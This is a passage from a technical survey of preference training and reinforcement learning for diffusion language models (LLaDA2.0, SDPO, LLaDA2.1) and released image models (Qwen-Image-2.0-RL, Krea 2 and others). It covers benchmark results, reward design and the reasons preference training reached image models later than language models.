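*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied preference training to much larger models. The team, mostly at Ant Group, converted two autoregressive models from the Ling family into diffusion models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. These models write one block of text at a time, usually 32 tokens, and denoise the tokens within each block together.

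After supervised fine-tuning, the team ran DPO on 1.5 million preference pairs with $\beta=0.1$. They estimated each ELBO from a single random sample, avoiding the eightfold computation of LLaDA 1.5. Using more pairs partly compensates for this because random errors average out across updates, but the bias from the curved loss remains. Block-by-block generation may also help. The network predicts each masked token with the earlier blocks fully visible, so its predictions probably depend less on which tokens are masked.

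The published scores show that a large diffusion language model can remain competitive after a standard preference stage, even with the estimate that takes the least compute. The 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2 over 47 benchmarks, compared with 72.2 for its autoregressive relative, Ling-flash-2.0. The smaller model scored 64.3, below the 65.8 of Ling-mini-2.0. Because these scores combine the effects of conversion, fine-tuning and DPO, they don't show how much DPO contributed or what more samples would have added.

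### Scoring each step exactly

Another approach avoids computing the likelihood of the whole text. At any step, the network predicts each hidden token separately, so multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the exact probability of a given completion when all the hidden tokens are filled in at once. *Discrete Diffusion Trajectory Alignment via Stepwise Decomposition* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this probability to train the model to prefer better completions at each noise level. The method is called SDPO but is unrelated to Diffusion-SDPO.

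For each prompt, SDPO takes several finished texts with rewards and hides some of their tokens. It measures, as a log-ratio, how much more probable the trained model makes the hidden tokens than the reference model does, and divides this by the share of hidden tokens so that heavily masked texts don't dominate. The loss matches the model's relative preferences among the texts to their relative rewards. With two texts and one preference label, the loss becomes a DPO loss at a single noise level.

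Han and colleagues prove that solving these separate problems also solves the alignment problem for the whole trajectory, provided the trajectory's reward is a particular sum of rewards for its steps. That reward is convenient, but it doesn't show which steps people would credit. The masked texts still come from the forward process.

The SDPO paper reports training LLaDA on UltraFeedback and compares SDPO with D2-DPO, another adaptation of DPO, and with diffu-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's, with a correction for answer length.

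| Training | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 52.9 | 10.6% |
| D2-DPO | 78.1 | 53.8 | 12.1% |
| diffu-GRPO | 80.5 | 53.5 | 12.6% |
| SDPO | 81.2 | 55.1 | 14.2% |

An experiment on protein design suggests that SDPO's advantage comes from comparing more samples. SDPO reached a predicted stability of 1.12 with 25 samples per protein structure, but only 0.53 with two, about the same as the 0.55 that Han and colleagues report for the LLaDA 1.5 method. When both methods learned from pairs, scoring single steps exactly brought no visible benefit over the ELBO.

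### Reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning program can record which tokens the model reveals at each step, much as DDPO saves an image's trajectory. But scoring every step takes one pass through the model per step. If the sampler randomly chooses which positions to reveal, each step's probability also depends on the probability of that choice. The analysis in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes separate terms for the tokens and the choice of positions.

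Most methods therefore use an estimate that takes less compute. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) describes a progression from diffu-GRPO to its refinement, coupled-GRPO, and then to losses based on the ELBO, and criticizes all of them for a mismatch between training and generation. For example, the random masks used in training hide different combinations of tokens than the model encounters when it generates text by revealing the most confident positions first. *GDSD* (2026) reports that ELBO methods work with as few as four masks per answer, but that their bias can make training collapse. SPG raises a lower bound on the likelihood of good answers but, to avoid lowering the ELBO of bad ones, lowers an upper bound on their likelihood instead.

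In *LLaDA2.1*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the largest test so far. They write that high variance and prohibitive computation had limited earlier reinforcement learning to small experiments. Their method uses PPO's clipped objective but replaces the probability ratio with an ELBO-based estimate. To compute this estimate quickly, they place a masked copy of the answer next to the clean one and score every block in one pass, using only the clean text before each block as context. This made the method practical for the 100-billion-parameter model.

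The averages below cover 33 benchmarks, and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition. Qwen3-30B-A3B is another autoregressive model.

| Model | Tokens per pass | Average | IFEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-flash-2.0 | 1 | 71.5 | 81.2 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 73.1 | 83.7 | 61.9 |
| LLaDA2.0-flash | 3.1 | 72.4 | 82.6 | 60.0 |
| LLaDA2.1-flash, quality setting | 3.6 | 73.5 | 83.6 | 63.3 |
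| LLaDA2.1-flash, fast setting | 5.9 | 72.3 | 83.4 | 63.3 |

LLaDA2.1 also learned to correct tokens that it had already revealed, so the gain of about one point can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Still, in these results, a diffusion model trained with an approximate likelihood performed about as well as autoregressive models trained by standard methods.

Google DeepMind combined reinforcement learning with distillation, as DMDR does for images. Its *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a diffusion model made from Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with about 25 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, a single online stage raised the rewards of the model's answers and reduced the number of denoising steps. DiffusionGemma writes each block of 256 tokens in about 12 passes and generates about 1,500 tokens per second on one H100. Its quality is still below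 that of the original Gemma 4.

### How closely the comparisons match

The missing likelihood delayed preference training of text diffusion models very little. LLaDA 1.5 came three months after LLaDA, and researchers applied DPO to a model with 100 billion parameters later the same year. These teams had advantages that image researchers lacked in 2022. Diffusion-DPO had already shown how to replace the likelihood with the ELBO, preference data for text was already available, and the LLaDA2.0 team had strong autoregressive models to convert. The short delay therefore shows that the obstacle was manageable with these advantages, but not how hard it was to find the first solution.

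None of the comparisons here gives an autoregressive model and a diffusion model of equal ability the same preference pairs, so none strictly tests whether preference training improves diffusion models less or requires more computation. The extra computation ranges from no additional ELBO samples in LLaDA2.0 to about eight times the work in LLaDA 1.5. Ordinary training takes about the same time for both kinds of model. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), small models with the same data, size and hardware took 107.9 minutes to pre-train as autoregressive models and 113.0 minutes as diffusion models.

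The closest matched pairs for comparing gains are the Ling and LLaDA models, which share autoregressive starting points but differ in later training. The larger diffusion model is slightly ahead of its Ling counterpart and the smaller one is slightly behind, so the pairs show no consistent disadvantage for diffusion models.

Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, matched the training data more closely, but only for supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and Dream-7B, a diffusion model converted from it, on the same 100,000 mathematics examples. They then added the change in Qwen's weights to the weights of the original Dream. This gave Dream much of the improvement it had gained from direct training, without any diffusion training on those examples. A parallel experiment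 with programming gave similar results.

The two kinds of training changed the model's weights in almost unrelated directions. For mathematics, the cosine similarity between the changes was 0.009, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Averaging the two changes often worked better than using either alone.

The method also works with published models trained with reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore train an autoregressive model, whose likelihoods are exact, and transfer part of the improvement to its diffusion descendant without estimating an ELBO. Qin and colleagues note that developers usually convert a pre-trained autoregressive model into a diffusion model but discard the autoregressive model's extensive post-training. Qin's team added the difference in weights between Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-tuned and base versions to Dream's base model, which raised its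 score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 19.4 points.

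## What released image models do after pre-training

Developers may not use a method in a released model until long after a research paper introduces it. Technical reports on released models show when developers adopted the method and what they combined it with.

Stable Diffusion 3 was an early example of preference training in an image model. When Stability AI described it in March 2024, about four months after Diffusion-DPO appeared, the company had already applied Diffusion-DPO to its large base models. Liu and colleagues call this step pivotal because Stable Diffusion 3 beat other open models and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 on GenEval. But the model also had a new architecture, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much preference training contributed. Stability AI also used DPO-tuned models when distilling SD3-Turbo, a faster version.

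### Preference training becomes routine

Preference training became a regular stage in 2025. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) lists four stages after pre-training for ByteDance's image model: continued training, supervised fine-tuning, alignment with human feedback, and prompt engineering. Seedream 2.0 went through a similar process. Tencent's pipeline, in *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), was longer and used several of the methods described above. Preference training also appears in *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), *Wan-Image* (2026), *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) and *SeFi-Image* (2026). *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026) give the fullest accounts. In November 2026, MiniMax listed reinforcement learning among several improvements in its open-weight H3-Image model, but did not name the method or measure its effect.

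| Model | Date | Preference stages, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | March 2024 | Diffusion-DPO |
| Seedream 3.0 | April 2025 | Alignment with human feedback |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | September 2025 | DPO in two stages, MixGRPO, SRPO and ReDA |
| Kandinsky 5.0 | November 2025 | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
| Wan-Image | April 2026 | Reinforcement learning, one domain after another |
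| HiDream-O1-Image | May 2026 | GRPO |
| Qwen-Image-2.0-RL | June 2026 | Separate reinforcement learning for generation and editing, then distillation |
| SeFi-Image | June 2026 | DiffusionNFT |
| Krea 2 | June 2026 | DPO variant, then GRPO-style reinforcement learning |
| MiniMax H3-Image | November 2026 | Reinforcement learning |

Most of these teams fine-tuned on curated images first. The HunyuanImage 3.0 and Krea 2 teams then trained on preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning. By 2025, new methods reached released models quickly. Tencent used MixGRPO and SRPO in HunyuanImage 3.0 the year they were published, and the SeFi-Image team adopted DiffusionNFT nine months after its publication. Tencent also added its own method, ReDA (Reward Distribution Alignment), which moves the model towards a distribution of high-reward images.

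### Pairs first, then rewards

Krea, a small company that makes tools for artists, followed pre-training with a "midtraining" stage to improve high-resolution images, text rendering and coverage of different subjects. It then fine-tuned separate models on small sets of attractive images from different domains and merged their weights. This reduced the excessive colour saturation and texture problems of earlier versions.

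The preference stage began with a large set of synthetic pairs. Most pairs included at least one image from the model being trained, so it didn't learn only from other models' images. The team then used only human labels, collected in-house from people who knew the model's weaknesses.

DPO had the same problem at this scale as in research experiments. Across different mixtures of data, training widened the margin between the preferred and rejected images by making both less likely. Lee reports that this moved the model away from its pre-training distribution and produced fine-grained artefacts late in training. Krea's variant, STPO, changes the DPO loss and adds a second loss term to limit the drift.

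For reinforcement learning, the team used four rewards, covering aesthetics, prompt-following, text rendering and structural errors. A vision-language model fine-tuned on the pairs already collected for DPO supplied the aesthetic reward. For prompt-following, a program splits each prompt into separate requirements and checks the image against them, instead of asking a judge for one overall score. The team needed the structural reward because training only for aesthetics and prompt-following produced images that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs, which general-purpose judges often missed.

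Alibaba's Qwen team went directly to using reward models. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language models to score images from 1 to 5, with separate reward models for how well the image matched the prompt, aesthetics and portraits. For image editing, they used separate rewards for following the instruction and preserving a person's face.

The Qwen team trained one reward model on image pairs and another on individual scores, then used each to train the image model. The score-based reward model led to cleaner, more detailed pictures. Xu and colleagues attribute this to scores containing more information, since a pair shows which image is better but not whether either is good. Their evidence is a visual comparison, which is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of the label format because the raters' instructions also differed. Raters who scored single images judged quality and fidelity,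 while those who compared pairs had to consider the match to the prompt first.

### Combining rewards without a joint likelihood

Several rewards need a common scale. Xu and colleagues compare each image with others made for the same prompt, separately for each reward, and then add the results:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_k^{(i)}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group, and the weights $w_k$ sum to one. Without this step, a prompt score that varies between 1 and 5 would outweigh a face score that varies between 0.80 and 0.84. But dividing by a small $\sigma_k$ also magnifies differences that may be noise. The team therefore generated several images for each prompt before training and discarded prompts whose combined reward varied too little.

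The model generated its training images in 40 deterministic steps. When Xu and colleagues trained it at all 40 noise levels, image quality deteriorated within a few iterations as the model exploited the rewards. Training on only some of the steps, mostly noisy ones, slowed the deterioration. They reduced the number of trained steps to control this reward hacking, not to save memory or computation.

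A model specialized for generation can become worse at editing, and the reverse. The team therefore trained two models and combined them by on-policy distillation. A student generates an image, and at each point along its own trajectory it learns to match the velocity of the teacher for that task:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_n\big\lVert v_\theta(x_{t_n},t_n,c)-v_{\mathrm{teacher}}(x_{t_n},t_n,c)\big\rVert^2\right]$$

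For language models, distillation usually minimizes the KL divergence between next-token distributions. The corresponding calculation is generally intractable for diffusion models, so Xu and colleagues derive their loss from an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the teacher's and student's distributions of finished images. The bound multiplies the student's velocity error by an exponential factor that depends on how sharply the teacher's velocity changes from one noisy image to another. This factor doesn't depend on the student, so minimizing the velocity error minimizes the bound, but a large factor makes the bound loose. In the team's visual comparisons, the student produced better images than a single model trained on both tasks and all the rewards together.

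### What the Qwen stages gained

Xu and colleagues compared the final model with the base model on their benchmark, Qwen-Image-Bench. Its judge is a network trained on more than 130,000 image-prompt pairs that 80 professional artists labelled. They also report Elo ratings, which come from users' votes on anonymous pairs of images from competing models.

| Measure | Base model | After reinforcement learning and distillation |
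|---|---|---|
| Overall benchmark score | 55.23 | 57.84 |
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 |
| Match to the prompt | 57.64 | 59.28 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 |
| Text-to-image rating (Elo) | 1115 | 1193 |
| Editing rating (Elo) | 1256 | 1349 |

A lead of 78 Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 61%, and a lead of 93 points to about 63%. These votes are stronger evidence than the benchmark, because the neural network that scores the benchmark may share the biases of the networks used as rewards.

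The preference stages added 2.6 points, less than the gain between generations. The original Qwen-Image scored 49.23 on the same benchmark, 6.0 points below the new base model. This comparison probably understates the contribution of better pre-training, because the original was a finished release and the new base model was not. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 is still well ahead, at 64.69.

### Was there too little preference data?

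A shortage of preference data is a plausible non-algorithmic reason for the delay. Public datasets of human comparisons appeared later for images than for text:

| Dataset | Content | Date | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary comparisons | Text | September 2020 | About 65,000 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Text | April 2022 | About 170,000 |
| ImageReward | Images | April 2023 | About 137,000 |
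| Pick-a-Pic, first version | Images | May 2023 | Over 500,000 |
| Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2) | Images | June 2023 | About 798,000 |

The one-year gap between Anthropic's dataset and ImageReward roughly matches the delay before the first preference methods for image models. When Lee, Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion in early 2023, they had to collect their own labels. Diffusion-DPO relied on Pick-a-Pic, so it could hardly have appeared in the same form a year earlier.

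But the shortage of image comparisons ended quickly. By June 2023, Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2 each contained more comparisons than the two text datasets combined, yet preference training didn't become routine in released image models until 2025. Developers could also have collected labels themselves earlier. OpenAI had hired its own contractors for InstructGPT, and a person can compare two pictures faster than two long answers.

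Large datasets can be a poor match for a new model, as Pick-a-Pic was for SDXL, so teams still collect their own data. Alibaba's *Wan-Image* team trained specialist annotators and monitored the quality of their work. It also used separate prompts for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so that the model couldn't earn high rewards by reproducing memorized answers.

*Kandinsky 5.0* further weakens the case for a data shortage. Its team built preference pairs with a rule of thumb instead of human annotation and used them to train a reward model, starting from Qwen2.5-VL, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model. The team reports very good results from the reinforcement learning that followed. This worked in late 2025, when strong vision-language models were freely available, but it would have been harder in 2022.

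### Weak reward models

Poor reward quality explains the later part of the delay better than a shortage of data does. Xu and colleagues write that early CLIP-based scorers were limited by a fixed architecture and transferred poorly between tasks. In the SRPO paper's tests on FLUX.1-dev, every method that raised the reward score lowered the share of excellent human ratings. A developer with a strong base model had little reason to release a version trained with such methods.

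Newer vision-language models can read text in a picture, identify objects and check the picture against several requirements in a prompt. The Krea, Qwen and Kandinsky teams all built reward models on them. Image alignment therefore depended partly on progress in language and vision-language models, and that dependence would have delayed it even if diffusion models had provided exact likelihoods.

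Weak reward models can't explain the whole lag, though. Diffusion-DPO doesn't need a reward model, and Stability AI adopted it within months. Reward models for text were imperfect too, which is why InstructGPT needed a KL penalty. The difficulty of building a good reward model may affect which method developers choose more than whether they use preferences at all. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of post-training, argues that DPO is particularly attractive for video because good reward models are hard to train. Raters can also compare video at different time scales.

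The older image scorers remain in use. *DreamLite* (2026) lists ImageReward, PickScore and versions 2 and 3 of HPS among the usual training targets.

### Tasks that a program can check

Some researchers did not need a reward model, because a program can check whether an image contains three red cups or spells a word correctly. *Flow-GRPO* made its largest gains on these tasks. The *HiDream-O1-Image* team included text-recognition accuracy among its rewards, and Lee describes prompt-following and text rendering as more concrete signals than aesthetics.

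GenEval appeared in October 2023. Its absence can't explain why image models were behind before then, because InstructGPT hadn't relied on checkable tasks either. Image researchers could also have built a similar test earlier, since Lee, Liu and colleagues' prompts already specified colours and counts, and object detectors were widely available.

Flow-GRPO used GenEval for training 19 months after the benchmark was released, but only four months after DeepSeek-R1 popularized reinforcement learning on checkable answers in language models. The timing suggests that image researchers were waiting for that training recipe more than for a benchmark. Checkable tasks explain where reinforcement learning helped image models most, but not why its use started late.

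### Guidance already did part of the work

A pre-trained language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Text-to-image models needed preference training less urgently because they learn from captioned images, and a user's description already resembles those captions.

They also had classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans described in 2022. During training, the program sometimes leaves out the prompt, so the network learns to denoise both with and without it. At generation time the sampler exaggerates the difference:

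$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big]$$

With $w=1$ this is the ordinary prediction for prompt $c$. Higher values of $w$ push the image towards features that distinguish it from images made without the prompt.

The noise prediction is proportional to the negative gradient of the log-density, so Bayes' rule reveals what this does. At each noise level, the guided prediction corresponds to the distribution

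$$p(x_t\mid c)\;p(c\mid x_t)^{\,w-1}$$

The first factor is the original model, and the second favours images whose prompt is easy to guess. Their product has the same form as the solution to the KL-penalized objective, with $\log p(c\mid x_t)$ as the reward and $\beta=1/(w-1)$, so a guidance strength of 5 would correspond to $\beta=0.25$. The match holds only one noise level at a time, because adding noise to the tilted distribution of clean images doesn't generally give the tilted distribution at the next level. But it explains how guidance can provide some of the benefit of alignment without raters, a reward model or additional training.

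Guidance can make a large difference. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score dropped substantially without it. Lee reports that reinforcement learning quickly brought Krea 2's unguided images much closer to its guided ones, so the effects of reinforcement learning and guidance overlap.

Guidance doesn't replace preference training. It can make a picture match the prompt more closely, but its formula contains nothing about attractive composition or correctly drawn hands. Flow-GRPO's large gain on GenEval was beyond what guidance had already achieved, so guidance had left a lot of room for improvement.

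Guidance also complicated training, because teams had to decide whether to use it when generating training images and when computing the loss, a decision language-model teams rarely face. When the Qwen team used guidance for both, training collapsed. When it used guidance for neither, rewards rose steadily, but the model gradually lost its command of styles and its knowledge of well-known people. The team therefore used guidance to generate the images but left it out of the loss. After its own tests, Krea's team left guidance out of the whole stage so that the training images would match the model being trained. The teams may have chosen differently because their base models depended on guidance to different degrees.

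### Preferences through data and prompts

Human taste shaped image models before anyone trained them on preference pairs. According to its model card, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on images that an aesthetic predictor had rated 5 or higher. Developers could then fine-tune a model on a smaller, hand-picked collection. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on only the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic worked better than Diffusion-DPO, which supports the idea that curated fine-tuning met part of the demand for preference alignment.

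Fine-tuning on selected examples can make a model worse once its own output is better than the examples available, as happened with SDXL in Lu and colleagues' experiments. Lee objects to automatic aesthetic filters because they may reject deliberate blur or softness as a defect. Krea's pre-training data therefore includes pictures that such a filter would remove. Language models also went through supervised fine-tuning before preference training, so curated data alone doesn't explain why image developers took longer to move beyond it.

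Developers can also train a model to rewrite the user's prompt instead of training the image model. The Seedream team treats prompt engineering as a separate post-training stage. Krea trained a language model to expand short requests into detailed descriptions, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with rewards based on the resulting images. The language model can compute the exact probability of the expanded text, so this part of the training doesn't need a likelihood from the diffusion model.

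The expander learned a single safe style that earned high rewards, a familiar problem, so Krea added a reward for visual differences among images made for the same request. When Krea gradually reduced this reward, the images quickly became more alike, so the team had to keep it throughout training.

### The lag at the end of 2026

Developers can now choose among preference pairs, reward gradients and several kinds of reinforcement learning, and new algorithms reach released models within months. In October 2026, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* applied preference training to other developers' finished models, FLUX.2 [dev] and the 9.3-billion-parameter Ideogram 4. The method trains small LoRA adapters in two stages, then averages the weights of the best version from each stage.

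Image models lagged further behind language models in routine use of preference training than in research. InstructGPT made preference training a standard part of language-model development in 2022, and the comparable change in released image models came about three years later, in 2025. In research, the first language-model and image-model papers in most pairs were two to fifteen months apart. Reports on image models now describe preference training as a normal stage. These reports are a selective sample because many commercial developers publish little about their training, but they cover several of the strongest open models. HiDream-O1-Image entered the Artificial Analysis text-to-image ranking in eighth place in May 2026, and Krea 2 reached the top ten.

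A lag in results is harder to establish. InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against a GPT-3 model of the same size, far more than the 61% implied by Qwen's Elo gain. But InstructGPT's figure includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, while Qwen's base model already produced good pictures. Qwen's smaller gain may therefore reflect a better starting model more than a weaker method.

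The engineering remains less mature. Xu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that earlier frameworks had mainly been shown to work with LoRA, and that training all the weights of an image model on several rewards and tasks was still underexplored. Lee calls Krea 2 the company's first major attempt at reinforcement learning. Its training and image generation ran on the same GPUs, and the team planned to separate them so both could run at once.
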